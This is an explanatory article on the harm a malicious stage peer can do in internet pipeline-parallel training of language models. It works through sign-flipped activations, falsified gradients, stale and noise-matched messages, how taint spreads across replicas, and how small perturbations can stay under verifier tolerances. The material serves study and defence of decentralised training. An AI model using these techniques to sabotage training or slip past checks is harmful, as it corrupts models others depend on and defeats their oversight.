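# What a malicious stage peer can do in pipeline-parallel training

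## Pipeline-parallel training and what one stage peer controls

Pipeline-parallel training divides a neural network that is too large for one machine into consecutive groups of layers, called stages, and runs each stage on a different machine. Examples enter at the first stage, and each machine applies its own layers and passes the result to the next. Large AI companies use the method inside data centres, where one owner controls every machine. In recent years researchers have extended it to the open internet, so that owners of ordinary graphics cards can jointly train a model that none of their cards could hold. The machine that runs a middle stage may then belong to a stranger, and the other machines use whatever numbers it sends them in their own computations.

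A machine in that position is a stage peer. It runs one stage and keeps that stage's weights, the adjustable numbers that training tunes.

### One training step

Training repeats a single step, often tens of thousands of times. In the forward pass, a batch of examples goes through the layers from first to last to produce predictions. A loss function then turns the gap between the predictions and the right answers into one number. In the backward pass, the machines apply the chain rule from the last layer back to the first to compute each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. If several machines have worked on different examples, they then average their weight gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce. Finally, the optimizer moves each weight a small distance against its gradient. Adam, a common optimizer for language models,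 also keeps running averages of each weight's past gradients and of their squares. These averages are called the optimizer state, and they carry the influence of one step's gradient into later steps.

The simplest way to spread this work over many machines is data parallelism, in which every worker holds the whole model, trains on different examples, and exchanges only weight gradients with the others. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a lecture on training methods, says this takes almost no extra effort because the model needs no changes, and recommends it when the model fits on one graphics processor. A model with billions of weights, plus its optimizer state, usually does not fit on a home computer's graphics processor.

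Pipeline parallelism splits the model as well as the work. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) describes how each stage applies its layers to the previous stage's output and sends the result onward. During the backward pass, the stage returns gradients to the machine that supplied its input. The forward message is an activation, and the backward message is an activation gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to that activation. Both are boundary messages, which have no equivalent in data parallelism.

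Pipeline-parallel training splits each batch into micro-batches to keep all the stages busy, so stage 3 can work on one micro-batch while stage 1 works on a later one. Schedules differ in when they update the weights. Snewin and Ajanthan, in *Asynchronous Pipeline Parallelism*, contrast GPipe, which sends all the micro-batches of a batch through the same weights and then updates every stage together, with asynchronous designs such as PipeDream, in which a stage updates after each backward pass without waiting for the others. Updating without waiting makes gradients stale. With P stages and an update on every micro-batch, the gradient at stage i arrives P − i updates late, so in a four-stage pipeline the delay is three updates at the first stage and zero at the last.

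Messages from honest peers in such a system are therefore somewhat out of date, and that alone can disturb training. In *Nesterov Method for Asynchronous Pipeline Parallel Optimization* (2025), an asynchronous variant of SWARM, Ryabinin and colleagues' system, trained unstably with no attacker, even at a lower learning rate.

### The grid of stages and replicas

Practical systems combine the two methods. Several stage peers run each stage. They are replicas of one another: they hold the same layers and process different micro-batches. The result is a grid with one column per stage and one row per pipeline. Boundary messages travel along the rows, and the all-reduce runs down each column. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, identify a peer by its stage s and replica number r, and define its forward output as

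h(s, r) = f_s( h(s−1, r); θ(s) )

where f_s stands for the stage's layers, h(s−1, r) for the activation that arrives from the previous stage, and θ(s) for the weights that all replicas of stage s share. An honest peer computes this function and sends the result. Nothing in the arithmetic forces it to.

In a fixed grid, each row is a permanent pipeline, so one slow or absent machine holds up the whole row. SWARM replaces the rows with temporary pipelines formed anew each iteration. Lightweight processes called trainers, which hold no weights, use a shared directory to find the peers currently serving each stage and assign each micro-batch to one of them. They assign work by speed, so a peer that takes half as long per example receives twice as many examples. If a peer fails to respond, the trainer reassigns the micro-batch to another replica and bans the peer until it next announces itself.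 Peers announce themselves every few minutes. They can also move to a stage that is short of machines, and newcomers to a stage download the current weights and optimizer statistics from the peers already there. Once a stage has accumulated enough gradients, its peers form groups, run the all-reduce and take the optimizer step.

Because routes change, a malicious peer has no permanent neighbour, and no single honest machine receives all of its messages. But over many micro-batches, it exchanges data with a large fraction of the peers in the adjoining stages, and it handles more than an even share of the traffic if its machine is fast.

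*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) adapts the SWARM design for Pluralis-8B, a language model of 8.6 billion parameters that Pluralis Research trained partly on outsiders' machines. Its trainers not only pick routes but also receive every activation, keep a copy and relay it to the next stage. For the backward pass, the trainer sends the same peer its saved input and the incoming activation gradient, and the peer recomputes its forward pass before calculating its gradients. A peer therefore normally handles both the forward and backward passes of any micro-batch that reaches it. Agora fixes the return route because its replicas drift slightly apart between averaging rounds, so a gradient from a different replica would not match the original activation. In a test with a model of about a billion parameters, random return routes left the loss roughly 0.4 higher after 8,000 steps,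 again with every peer honest.

### An honest step in numbers

A pipeline with one weight per stage is small enough to follow by hand. In this example, four stages multiply their inputs by 2, 3, 0.5 and 1, the pipeline's input is 1, and the target is 4.

In the forward pass, the stages output 2, 6, 3 and 3. The last output is the prediction, so the error is 3 − 4 = −1 and the loss, half the squared error, is 0.5. The derivative of this loss with respect to the prediction equals the error, so the backward pass starts with −1. Each stage multiplies the activation gradient it receives by its input to get its weight gradient, and by its weight to get the message it sends to the previous stage.

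| Stage | Weight | Activation in | Activation out | Activation gradient in | Weight gradient | Activation gradient out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 (the input) | 2 | −1.5 | −1.5 | none |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 | −0.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | −1 | −6 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 (the prediction) | −1 (from the loss) | −3 | −1 |

All four weight gradients are negative, so gradient descent increases every weight. It subtracts the learning rate times the gradient from each weight, and with a learning rate of 0.01 the weights become 2.015, 3.01, 0.56 and 1.03. The same input now produces an output of about 3.50, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.13.

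Every weight gradient in the table is the product of one number from upstream and one from downstream. Stage 3 computes −6 by multiplying the 6 from stage 2 by the −1 from stage 4. It doesn't have the original input, the target, or the other stages' weights, so it cannot check either factor or tell whether stage 2 made up the 6.

In a real model, each of these scalars is a large array. One uncompressed activation in Pluralis-8B has 4,096 rows, one per token, and 5,120 columns, or about 671 megabits per micro-batch. Avraham and colleagues shrink it about a hundredfold by confining it to a subspace that all stages share. This leaves roughly 51 numbers per token, few enough to send over a home internet connection.

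### The attacker

The attacker to consider is one stage peer in the middle of the pipeline that joined by the ordinary route. It sees the boundary messages that reach it and the state that it holds, and nothing else inside the run. It has no access to the training text, the labels or the weights of other stages. (It may know roughly how training is going, since a project can publish its average loss, as Pluralis does on a public dashboard.) Four things are under its control:

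- The activations it sends forward, which the next stage takes as its input.
- The activation gradients it sends backward, from which the previous stage computes its own weight gradients.
- Its contribution to the all-reduce. In SWARM this consists of weight gradients. In Agora each replica takes its own optimizer steps, and every 20 steps the replicas average 5% of their weights, so the contribution there is a slice of the weights themselves.
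- The weights and optimizer state in its memory, which its owner can rewrite at any time.

Only the all-reduce contribution goes into an average with matching values from other peers. The boundary messages go straight into somebody else's computation.

In *Position*, Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) assume a stronger attacker than this. It knows the entire framework and most of the training details, and it may be in the only pipeline, because they expect most people who start such a run to afford just one. The attacks they test don't need the extra knowledge, since flipping signs or adding noise requires only the message at hand. Dolatabadi and colleagues allow several malicious peers in a stage, as long as they are fewer than half of its replicas. They first assume that these peers don't collude, then relax that assumption. A lone middle peer with limited knowledge is therefore close to the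 weakest attacker in the literature, and a better-informed group can do anything it can.

Faulty and malicious peers may both send bad numbers, but a malicious peer can choose them to serve a goal and adapt them as training continues. Internet training has to survive constant failure. Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures among the outside machines in 40 days, and they designed the system for that turnover. Trainers skip unresponsive workers, and a worker shuts itself down if it finds invalid values in its gradients or misses two of its last three averaging rounds. These measures handle late, missing or malformed messages and problems that a worker's own software reports. A malicious peer can reply on time with an array of the right shape and believable values, and its owner has no reason to leave the self-check running. A damaged graphics processor might produce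 a similar array by accident.

Some peers cheat to save effort. Where a project pays its contributors, or ranks them as the Pluralis dashboard does, a peer can gain by returning filler and claiming credit for the work. Two of the attacks that Dolatabadi and colleagues define fit this motive well. In one, the peer submits a constant array without doing the computation, and in the other it replays values from earlier steps. This motive makes the attack no less harmful to the next stage, but it does affect what would stop the sender. Unlike a saboteur, a peer that wants the reward has a reason to compute honestly once cheating would leave it worse off than doing the work.

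Lu and colleagues describe a spying peer that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct private training data from the activations and gradients that pass through it. This doesn't change the trained model, but it is serious if the data are medical or legal records.

### Why studies trust the first and last stages

Lu and colleagues treat the two ends of the pipeline as trustworthy because the party that starts the training owns the data and labels, which enter there. Dolatabadi and colleagues make the same assumption because these stages process user data and compute the loss, and so need protection.

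Pluralis-8B followed the same pattern for a more practical reason. Outsiders could join only the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last on stable cloud machines with fast connections. Avraham and colleagues note that their compression method makes the first stage about as light as a middle one, which could open it to outsiders as well.

A dishonest last stage is considerably more dangerous, because every activation gradient starts there, as does the loss figure operators use to judge the run. Suppose the last stage in the scalar example replaces the target 4 with 2. The error becomes +1, every weight gradient changes sign, and all four weights shrink when they should grow, yet the reported loss is still exactly 0.5. A dishonest first stage would handle the text itself, so it could swap examples or react to chosen words, whereas a middle peer has to infer what it can from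 activations. Results from studies that assume the first and last stages are honest apply only to dishonest middle stages.

### Internet runs with outside participants

Pluralis Research provides the clearest public cases of strangers holding stages of a pipeline. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* lists three runs up to September 2026:

| Run | Date | Training tokens | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|---|
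| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 36.6 billion | Predecessor to Agora |
| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 531.8 billion | Replicas average a small share of their weights |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 62.4 billion | Peers route micro-batches directly to one another |

Pluralis Research's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* reports more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards for the first of these. The second is the best documented. It ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026, and Avraham and colleagues put its training data at 500 billion tokens, slightly below the figure in the company's own list. Pluralis trained alone for the first 5,000 steps and then opened the run to the public. In all, 330 outside machines took part, at most about 60 at a time.

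The middle stage that Avraham and colleagues examine most closely had 4 machines from Pluralis and 12 from contributors. If all 16 ran at the same speed, each would process about a sixteenth of the run's micro-batches. But the 330 machines belonged to 176 operators, so some operators ran more than one, and one dishonest operator could control more than one peer.

The change of routing in Pluralis-13B affects where defensive checks can run. When trainers relay every boundary message, each message passes through a machine other than its sender and receiver, and Dolatabadi and colleagues propose running their checks there. Direct routing between peers removes the central relay, so any check would have to run somewhere else.

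Other well-known projects are weaker examples, or examples of something different. 0G Labs (2026) announced in a press release that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using pipeline parallelism over ordinary 1-gigabit connections and technology developed with China Mobile. The announcement does not establish that anyone outside the project held a stage. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet with peers who did not have to trust one another, but that run appears to have been data-parallel between peers, in which case no boundary messages passed between strangers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* names Prime Intellect and Nous Research alongside Pluralis as companies that have trained models at scale in a decentralised way, but that description applies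 however the model is split. Gensyn and Macrocosmos, the developer of IOTA, are also active in decentralised training, so there may be more pipelines open to outsiders than the three Pluralis runs.

Avraham and colleagues report no malicious stage peer in Pluralis-8B. They describe network trouble, failed averaging rounds and a mass departure around step 40,000, from which the loss recovered within a few thousand steps. Their silence on sabotage is only weak evidence that none took place. The admission service checked that each newcomer ran an unmodified copy of the software, and signed credentials let peers confirm each other's identity, but neither measure tests whether an activation is correct. They acknowledge that once a machine has joined, the operator has no privileged channel for confirming that it is doing its work. Monitoring relied on what the machines published or reported about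 themselves, with automatic alerts for signs such as a diverging loss or exploding gradients. Large-scale sabotage would probably have shown up in those signals, but modest damage might not have. Pluralis Research's undated *Overview* page still lists defence against disruptive peers as future work and "not yet implemented", though it may predate the admission checks.

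## How one false message reaches every other stage

A false boundary message does most of its damage through honest peers. An honest peer that receives one runs its layers correctly, but its output is wrong because a malicious peer falsified the input. Such an output is tainted. Taint spreads downstream with the activations. It also spreads upstream, because the final loss is wrong and so are the gradients computed from it. When replicas average their weight gradients, taint spreads to pipelines that never handled the false message.

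### A false activation

Take a pipeline of p stages and leave out the replica number, so that h(s) is the honest output of stage s. A malicious peer at stage s sends h(s) + δ instead, where δ is whatever it has added. If δ is small, the output of stage s+1 changes by about J(s+1) · δ. Here J(s+1) is that stage's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of each of its outputs with respect to each of its inputs. Every later stage multiplies the change by its own Jacobian, so the last stage's output changes by

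Δh(p) ≈ J(p) · J(p−1) ⋯ J(s+1) · δ

The loss function compares this altered output with the right answer, and the backward pass starts from the resulting error. Let g(k) be the activation gradient that stage k receives. As in the scalar example, an honest stage uses it twice:

weight gradient of stage k = A(k)ᵀ · g(k)

message to stage k−1: g(k−1) = J(k)ᵀ · g(k)

A(k) is the table of derivatives of the stage's output with respect to the stage's weights. The superscript T means transpose, which is the same table read from outputs back to inputs.

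Stages after s compute every term in these formulas incorrectly, because they evaluate A(k) and J(k) at a false input and their g(k) comes from a false loss. Stages before s have the correct A(k) and J(k), since they finished their forward pass before the false message existed. Their g(k) is still wrong, and because it multiplies the other terms, their weight gradients are wrong too.

Suppose stage 2 in the scalar pipeline with weights 2, 3, 0.5 and 1 computes 6 but sends −6, and otherwise follows the protocol. Stage 3 halves this to −3, which stage 4 outputs unchanged. The target is 4, so the error goes from −1 to −7 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 24.5.

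| Stage | Honest activation out | Activation out in the attack | Honest weight gradient | Weight gradient in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | −1.5 | −10.5 |
| 2 | 6 | −6 (false) | −1 | −7 |
| 3 | 3 | −3 | −6 | 42 |
| 4 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 21 |

The gradients at stages 3 and 4 have changed sign, so gradient descent shrinks two weights that it should increase. Stage 1's gradient keeps its sign but is seven times too large. Stage 2 multiplied the returning gradient, −3.5, by its real weight, 3, to get −10.5. But the activation it sent matched a weight of −3, for which the chain rule would have given +10.5. Stage 1 therefore receives a gradient that matches neither the honest loss nor the loss the pipeline actually computed.

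If this is the only pipeline, a step at a learning rate of 0.01 changes the weights to 2.105, 3.07, 0.08 and 0.79. When the same input next goes through, with every stage honest, the output is 0.41 and the loss is 6.45, about thirteen times the starting loss. Without the false number, the step would have cut the loss to 0.13.

### A false gradient

Stage 2 can also send the correct activation and falsify only the gradient it sends back to stage 1, replacing −1.5 with +1.5. Stages 3 and 4 have already computed their gradients from correct numbers, so their updates in this step are still correct. Stage 1 lowers its weight to 1.985 instead of raising it to 2.015, and the next output is 3.446 instead of 3.498. The loss still falls, but to about 0.153 rather than the 0.126 it would reach with the correct gradient.

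The damage is this small partly by chance. To first order, a step of gradient descent lowers the loss by the learning rate times the sum of the squared weight gradients, which here is 2.25 + 1 + 36 + 9 = 48.25. Stage 1 contributes 2.25, less than 5% of the total. If stage 1 had contributed the 36 instead, the same flip would have raised the loss.

In general, if stage s adds ε to the gradient it sends back, the weight gradient of an earlier stage k changes by

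A(k)ᵀ · J(k+1)ᵀ ⋯ J(s−1)ᵀ · ε

This formula is exact for errors of any size, unlike the one for activations, because the forward pass has already fixed every table and the backward pass only multiplies by them. *Clapping* (2025), on compressed messages in pipeline training, derives the same kind of product for compression errors from honest stages and notes that the product can amplify those errors significantly.

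Dolatabadi and colleagues write that a false activation affects the forward pass of every later layer and the backward pass of all layers, while a false gradient affects only the gradients of earlier layers. That is true within one step. In the next step, stage 1 multiplies its input by 1.985, and stages 2, 3 and 4 all compute on the result, so a false gradient also reaches later stages, one update late and in a weaker form.

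### From one pipeline to all of them

Suppose several pipelines process the same example, and only one of them contains the dishonest stage 2, which again sends −6 for 6. Each stage averages its weight gradients over all the pipelines and takes a step at a learning rate of 0.01. The next forward pass, with every stage honest, then gives these results:

| Pipelines in the average | Average weight gradient at stage 3 | Next output | Next loss |
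|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, all honest | −6 | 3.50 | 0.13 |
| 16, one tainted | −3 | 3.28 | 0.26 |
| 8, one tainted | 0 | 3.06 | 0.44 |
| 4, one tainted | 6 | 2.63 | 0.94 |
| 1, tainted | 42 | 0.41 | 6.45 |

With eight pipelines, the seven honest gradients of −6 at stage 3 add up to −42, and the tainted 42 cancels them, so stage 3 doesn't update. Stage 4 doesn't update either, for the same reason. With four pipelines, the loss ends above its initial 0.5 in all four, though three never handled the false number. Real runs usually limit the size of a single update through gradient clipping or Adam's scaling, so a jump like the one in the last row is unlikely, but these limits don't correct the direction of a bad step.

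Every replica in the all-reduce at stages 1, 3 and 4 is honest and submits exactly the gradient it computed, so a defence that looks for dishonest contributors to an average has none to find there.

Agora's averaging scheme slows this spread. A tainted gradient at first changes only the weights of the honest peers that computed it. The scheme averages 5% of the weights every 20 steps, so it takes at least 400 steps to cover them all. Meanwhile, the affected peers keep processing new micro-batches and send slightly wrong activations to other peers.

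Some evidence on how long the effect of a bad update lasts comes from silent data corruption, a hardware fault in which a processor returns wrong results without signaling an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared healthy machines with faulty ones that a cloud operator had withdrawn from service. The faults mostly caused small disturbances to individual computations and gradients, but they could lead models to end up with different final weights, and some caused spikes in the loss. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) studied intermittent faults in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Some faults caused short-lived spikes, and others made the weights permanently diverge from those of a fault-free run.

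Altenbernd and Wiesner recompute the latest training step when an update looks harmful. This suits an intermittent fault, which will probably be absent the second time, but a malicious peer can send the same false message again. The peer can also deliberately choose the direction of its error, so an error of a given size may do more harm than the results for hardware faults suggest.

### When an error grows and when it fades

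The product of the stages' Jacobians determines how large a change is when it reaches the end of the pipeline. A Jacobian's spectral norm is the most it can stretch any change. If each of ten stages stretches a change by a factor of 1.2, the change arrives about six times as large. If each multiplies it by 0.8, about a tenth remains. *Subspace Networks* (2025) derives an upper bound of this type for compression errors. The bound for the lower layers can grow exponentially with depth if the weight matrices have large enough spectral norms.

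A false change can do serious harm even if later stages shrink it. In the scalar example, the Jacobians are the weights, and stage 3's weight of 0.5 cuts the false change from −12 to −6. Every weight gradient is still seven times its honest size, because the honest error at the output is only −1. As training reduces the honest errors, a false change of the same size becomes larger relative to them.

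Two design features of transformers, the networks behind current language models, modify this picture. One is the residual connection, in which each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it, so a running sum, called the residual stream, passes through the whole network. The Jacobian of such a layer is I + F, where I leaves a change unchanged and F is the layer's own response to it. An error therefore passes through unless some layer's response cancels it. *ResBM* (2026) describes the stream as carrying information across all layers and as essential for stable optimisation.

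When the model is split between transformer layers, each stage sends the next one the full residual stream, including everything earlier stages have added to it. A malicious peer that reverses its output therefore reverses the earlier stages' contributions along with its own, and the residual connection gives those contributions no path around that peer.

Honest systems can sometimes cancel an error further along the stream. *Echo* (2026) does this for rounding errors in tensor parallelism, which splits individual layers across devices, by recording each error exactly and adding corrections at later layers. A peer downstream of a malicious stage can't do the same because it has only the corrupted sum and no record of δ. *Echo* also explains why a later training step can't correct the error. A hidden state is produced once, consumed by the next layer and never communicated again, whereas a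 worker can add the uncorrected error in one step's weight gradient to the next step's.

The other feature is normalisation. Most current language models rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. With the common variant that divides a vector by its root mean square, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13). A peer that only multiplies its message by ten therefore gives the next layer almost the same input as before. The larger message still does some harm, because that layer and later ones add normal-sized results to a stream that is ten times too large, so their contributions count for less. Normalisation doesn't correct a change of direction. If the peer sends (−3, −4) instead of (3, 4), the next layer reads roughly (−0.85, −1.13), which is the right size but points in the opposite direction.

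Research on compressing boundary messages shows how errors spread even without an attacker. *Learned Subspace Compression for Communication-Efficient Pipeline Parallelism* (2026) explains that any distortion in a pipeline passes into later layers and back into the gradients, accumulating from stage to stage, whereas compression errors in data parallelism can average out across workers. *ResBM* cites a finding by Bian and colleagues that the resulting loss of convergence gets worse in deeper models.

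But the same research shows that a pipeline can tolerate a good deal of distortion. When the models in *Learned Subspace Compression* compressed messages sixteenfold, their loss stayed within about 0.08 of the loss without compression. The stages learn the compression together with the task, so the rest of the network can adapt to it. A malicious peer can change the errors it introduces at any time, which gives the network less chance to adapt.

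### The published amplification bound

Dolatabadi and colleagues try to put a ceiling on the damage. Their lemma concerns a malicious replica at stage s that adds a small δ to its activation, where d replicas run the stage. It bounds the change in that stage's averaged weight gradient:

size of the change ≤ (G_s / d) · ‖δ‖, with G_s = L_θ(s) · L_f(s+1) ⋯ L_f(p)

‖δ‖ is the length of the added vector. L_θ(s) is the most that stage s's output can change per unit change in its weights, and each L_f(j) is the most that stage j's output can change per unit change in its input. G_s is the amplification factor. If a fraction γ of the replicas is malicious and each adds a vector of length at most ε, the bound becomes γ · G_s · ε.

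The proof has a faulty step. It sets the change in the activation gradient equal to the product of the downstream Jacobians times δ. That product is the change in the last stage's output, as in the formula for Δh(p) above. An activation gradient is already a first derivative of the loss, so to first order it changes by a second derivative times δ:

Δg(s) ≈ H(s) · δ

where H(s) is the second derivative of the loss with respect to h(s), or in other words the curvature of everything downstream. If the later stages are linear, H(s) = Mᵀ · C · M, where M is the product of their Jacobians and C is the curvature of the loss function itself. The Jacobians come in twice. Nonlinear stages add further terms for their own curvature.

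In the scalar example, viewed from stage 2's output, M is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and C is 1, so the second derivative is 0.25. Multiplying this by the false change of −12 gives −3, which matches the change from −0.5 to −3.5 in the gradient that stage 2 receives. The lemma's step instead gives 0.5 × −12 = −6. The published upper bound still holds here, because it allows stage 2's weight gradient to change by 12 and the actual change is 6.

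The formula stops holding once the downstream stages amplify changes more than they shrink them. If stage 3's weight is changed to 2 and stage 2 adds just 0.1 to its message, stage 2's weight gradient goes from 32 to 32.8, a change of 0.8, while the formula allows at most 0.4. A simpler problem is that multiplying the loss by 100 makes every gradient, and every change in a gradient, 100 times larger, but G_s stays the same because it doesn't depend on the loss.

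If H(s) is bounded, a small enough error δ in an activation still changes the stage's gradient by at most a constant times the size of δ. The correct constant is L_θ(s) times a bound on H(s). Averaging over d replicas divides the effect of a single one by d. An attacker who has to keep δ small to escape a check can therefore do only proportionate damage to that stage's averaged gradient. This argument doesn't support the numerical value of G_s, and the lemma doesn't cover attacks such as a sign flip, in which δ is twice the size of the message.

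The lemma is also limited to the weight gradient of stage s, the one gradient that the malicious peer computes itself and could misreport in the all-reduce anyway. In the scalar attack, stage 2's gradient changed by 6, while those of stages 1, 3 and 4 changed by 9, 48 and 24. Dolatabadi and colleagues use the lemma in a theorem stating that training with undetected attackers still settles near a point where the gradient is zero, but that theorem requires a bound on the error in the whole model's gradient. A repaired proof would have to bound the changes at every stage, including the later ones, which receive false inputs.

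Dolatabadi and colleagues also infer from the bound that earlier stages typically have larger amplification factors, because a disturbance there passes through more stages. But a longer product is larger only if the extra factors multiply to more than one. In the honest scalar pipeline, G_s is 1.5, 1, 6 and 3 for stages 1 to 4, so it is highest at stage 3.

Even a correct upper bound on damage would not show that early stages do the most harm. The bound could be 100 for an early stage and 10 for a late one, while the actual damage is 1 and 9. Counting the stages that a false message reaches doesn't show this either. In a sixteen-stage pipeline, a false activation from stage 2 corrupts the inputs of fourteen later stages, while one from stage 12 corrupts only four. But a false gradient from stage 12 reaches eleven earlier stages, while one from stage 2 reaches only one.

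The main experiments were not designed to test whether harm depends on which stage a malicious worker occupies. Dolatabadi and colleagues placed the same share of malicious workers at every stage, and the main results of Lu and colleagues compare attack rates, not positions. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence by simulating hardware faults in two models of roughly a billion parameters or fewer. Harm from forward-pass faults depended strongly on which computation they hit. Faults on the path that produces queries and keys, the vectors that determine which words attend to which, caused lasting deviations. In the backward pass, the magnitudes of the gradients mattered more than the fault's location. These locations are inside a transformer layer, so the results don't rank stages by depth, but they suggest that depth alone is a poor guide to harm.

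### An honest peer can look guilty

A check that compares each peer's output with the stage's usual output will often flag the wrong peer. In the scalar attack, stage 3 does all its arithmetic correctly, yet it outputs −3 instead of its usual 3 and sends back a gradient of −3.5 instead of the usual −0.5.

The sign flip also makes stage 2's own message look strange, but a smaller change may go unnoticed there. Suppose a false activation deviates by half of what the check tolerates, and each later stage multiplies the deviation by 1.3. After three more stages, the deviation is 1.1 times the tolerance, so the check first flags an honest peer three stages after the culprit. Dolatabadi and colleagues call this the cascading effect. They monitor each boundary with a trusted machine, called a verifier, that compares messages with a running average of earlier ones.

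Verifiers can limit the spread by tracing alarms from the first stage onwards. When a verifier flags a peer, it signals the downstream verifiers to label further anomalies in that micro-batch as tainted from upstream and to leave those messages out of their averages. In the backward pass, the verifiers replace the affected gradients with the stored average so honest peers can keep training. They handle a false gradient the same way, but trace towards the earlier stages. This protects honest peers if the malicious peer sets off the first alarm, but if its message stays within the tolerance, the tracing starts from an honest peer.

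The detection system normally bans a peer only after five violations, and a long enough run of clean steps removes one, but an extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban. In a fixed grid, the same honest neighbours would be blamed every time. SWARM's changing routes spread the violations over many peers, which gives each peer time to have them removed. The system still flagged honest workers in tests. When malicious workers replayed old activations in a model of 1.2 billion parameters, only 37.5% of the flagged workers were malicious. That figure doesn't show how many of the other flagged workers had received tainted inputs.

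Repeating the computation avoids this particular confusion. In Lu and colleagues' scheme, each stage keeps a copy of the previous stage's layers and checks whether the reported input produces the reported output. Stage 3 would pass this check, since −6 times 0.5 is −3.

If stage i+1 raises an alarm, stage i may have sent a false result, or stage i+1 may be lying about an honest one. Stage i−1 may also have sent different values to the two stages, since each stage sends its output two stages ahead as a cross-check. Routing all messages through a trusted server rules out stage i−1, but it doesn't show which of the other two is at fault. Lu and colleagues therefore bypass both for that iteration, which means that with a single attacker, one honest stage is always bypassed too.

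## False activations sent forward

The harm a false activation does depends largely on how much of the honest one it preserves, which ranges from nothing for an array of zeros to almost everything for an honest activation with a little noise added.

### Kinds of false message

Dolatabadi and colleagues define seven ways to falsify a boundary message. They treat a full sign flip as rescaling by −1, but it has its own row in the table. The honest message in the table is (4, −1, 2, 3). The last column applies when the peer running the next stage knows what honest messages usually look like, but not which input produced this one.

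| Kind | Example | What it keeps | Could the next stage notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Only the shape | Yes, because all the values are identical |
| Random | (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.1) | Only the shape | Usually, from the wrong size and spread |
| Rescaled | (40, −10, 20, 30) | The direction | Only if the factor is far from 1 |
| All signs flipped | (−4, 1, −2, −3) | Every magnitude | Not from the size, but perhaps from positions that normally have one sign |
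| Some signs flipped at random | (4, 1, 2, 3) | Every magnitude and some of the signs | Hard if few signs change |
| Stale | (1, 3, −2, 2), an honest output for earlier text | Everything except the link to the current text | No, unless it kept the earlier message |
| Noise added | (4.6, −1.3, 1.5, 3.2) | The signal, less clearly | Only if the noise is large |
| Matched noise | (−0.6, 4.2, 1.2, 3.2) | Roughly the average and spread | Not from those two figures, but perhaps from finer patterns |

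An honest stage could easily check for an all-zero message, since a working transformer stage practically never outputs identical values everywhere. Lu and colleagues therefore overstate the difficulty when they argue that an honest stage can't tell whether even such a message is false. Their argument is stronger for subtler changes. Activations vary more with the training data than gradients do, so a limit tight enough to catch a modest falsification would also reject honest messages computed from unusual text.

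Inspection is least useful against stale messages, which are real outputs of the right stage but belong to different text. Their size, spread and internal patterns match those of honest messages. The next stage could recognise an exact repeat if it had stored the original, but where routes change, the original may have gone to another peer. Honest messages in asynchronous pipelines are also out of date, but in a milder sense, because they still belong to the micro-batch in progress.

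### The first experiments

The first experiments on false activations appear to be those Lu and colleagues presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2024. Their attacks are untargeted, meaning they are designed to stop the model from learning rather than to plant hidden behaviour.

They used a single pipeline of six machines, with no replicas. The attacker controls one middle stage at a time, and its position can vary. In the forward attack, that stage reverses the sign of every value in its activation. In the backward attack, it discards the activation gradient and sends random numbers from a standard normal distribution instead. Lu, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study, define the attack rate as the share of training iterations under attack. (That version also swaps the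 usual meanings of "targeted" and "untargeted" in its definitions.)

Lu and colleagues started from published models and fine-tuned them, which means that they continued training on new text. The models came from the GPT-2, OPT and Bloom families and had between 345 million and 7 billion weights. The measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 40 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. These are the results for two models on three collections of text:

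| Model and text | No attack | Forward, rate 0.3 | Forward, rate 0.7 | Backward, rate 0.3 | Backward, rate 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M, Wikipedia | 29.8 | 24.8 | 52.4 | 27.7 | 2,128 |
| OPT-350M, paper abstracts | 22.6 | 20.9 | 1,384 | 56.1 | 1,384 |
| OPT-350M, web pages | 41.4 | 38.3 | 3,578 | 355 | 3,584 |
| GPT2-1.5B, Wikipedia | 40.1 | 56.4 | 2,504 | 25.5 | 788 |
| GPT2-1.5B, paper abstracts | 35.3 | 28.9 | 843 | 23.4 | 275 |
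| GPT2-1.5B, web pages | 53.4 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

At a rate of 0.7, the forward attack multiplied perplexity by between 24 and 86 in five of the six cases. In the sixth, OPT on Wikipedia text, perplexity less than doubled. Lu and colleagues write that the increase exceeds 200 times at this rate, but the largest increase in their results for either attack is about 87 times.

Surprisingly, at a rate of 0.3, four of the six models under forward attack ended with a lower perplexity than the unattacked model. Lu and colleagues suspect overfitting, in which a model trains for so long on a small set of text that it does worse on new text. The 2023 version adds that they trained without dropout, a common safeguard that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Occasional false activations might have had a similar effect. If so, the unattacked runs are a poor baseline, and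 the lower figures don't show that a light attack is safe. At the same rate, GPT-2's perplexity on web pages rose from 53 to 989.

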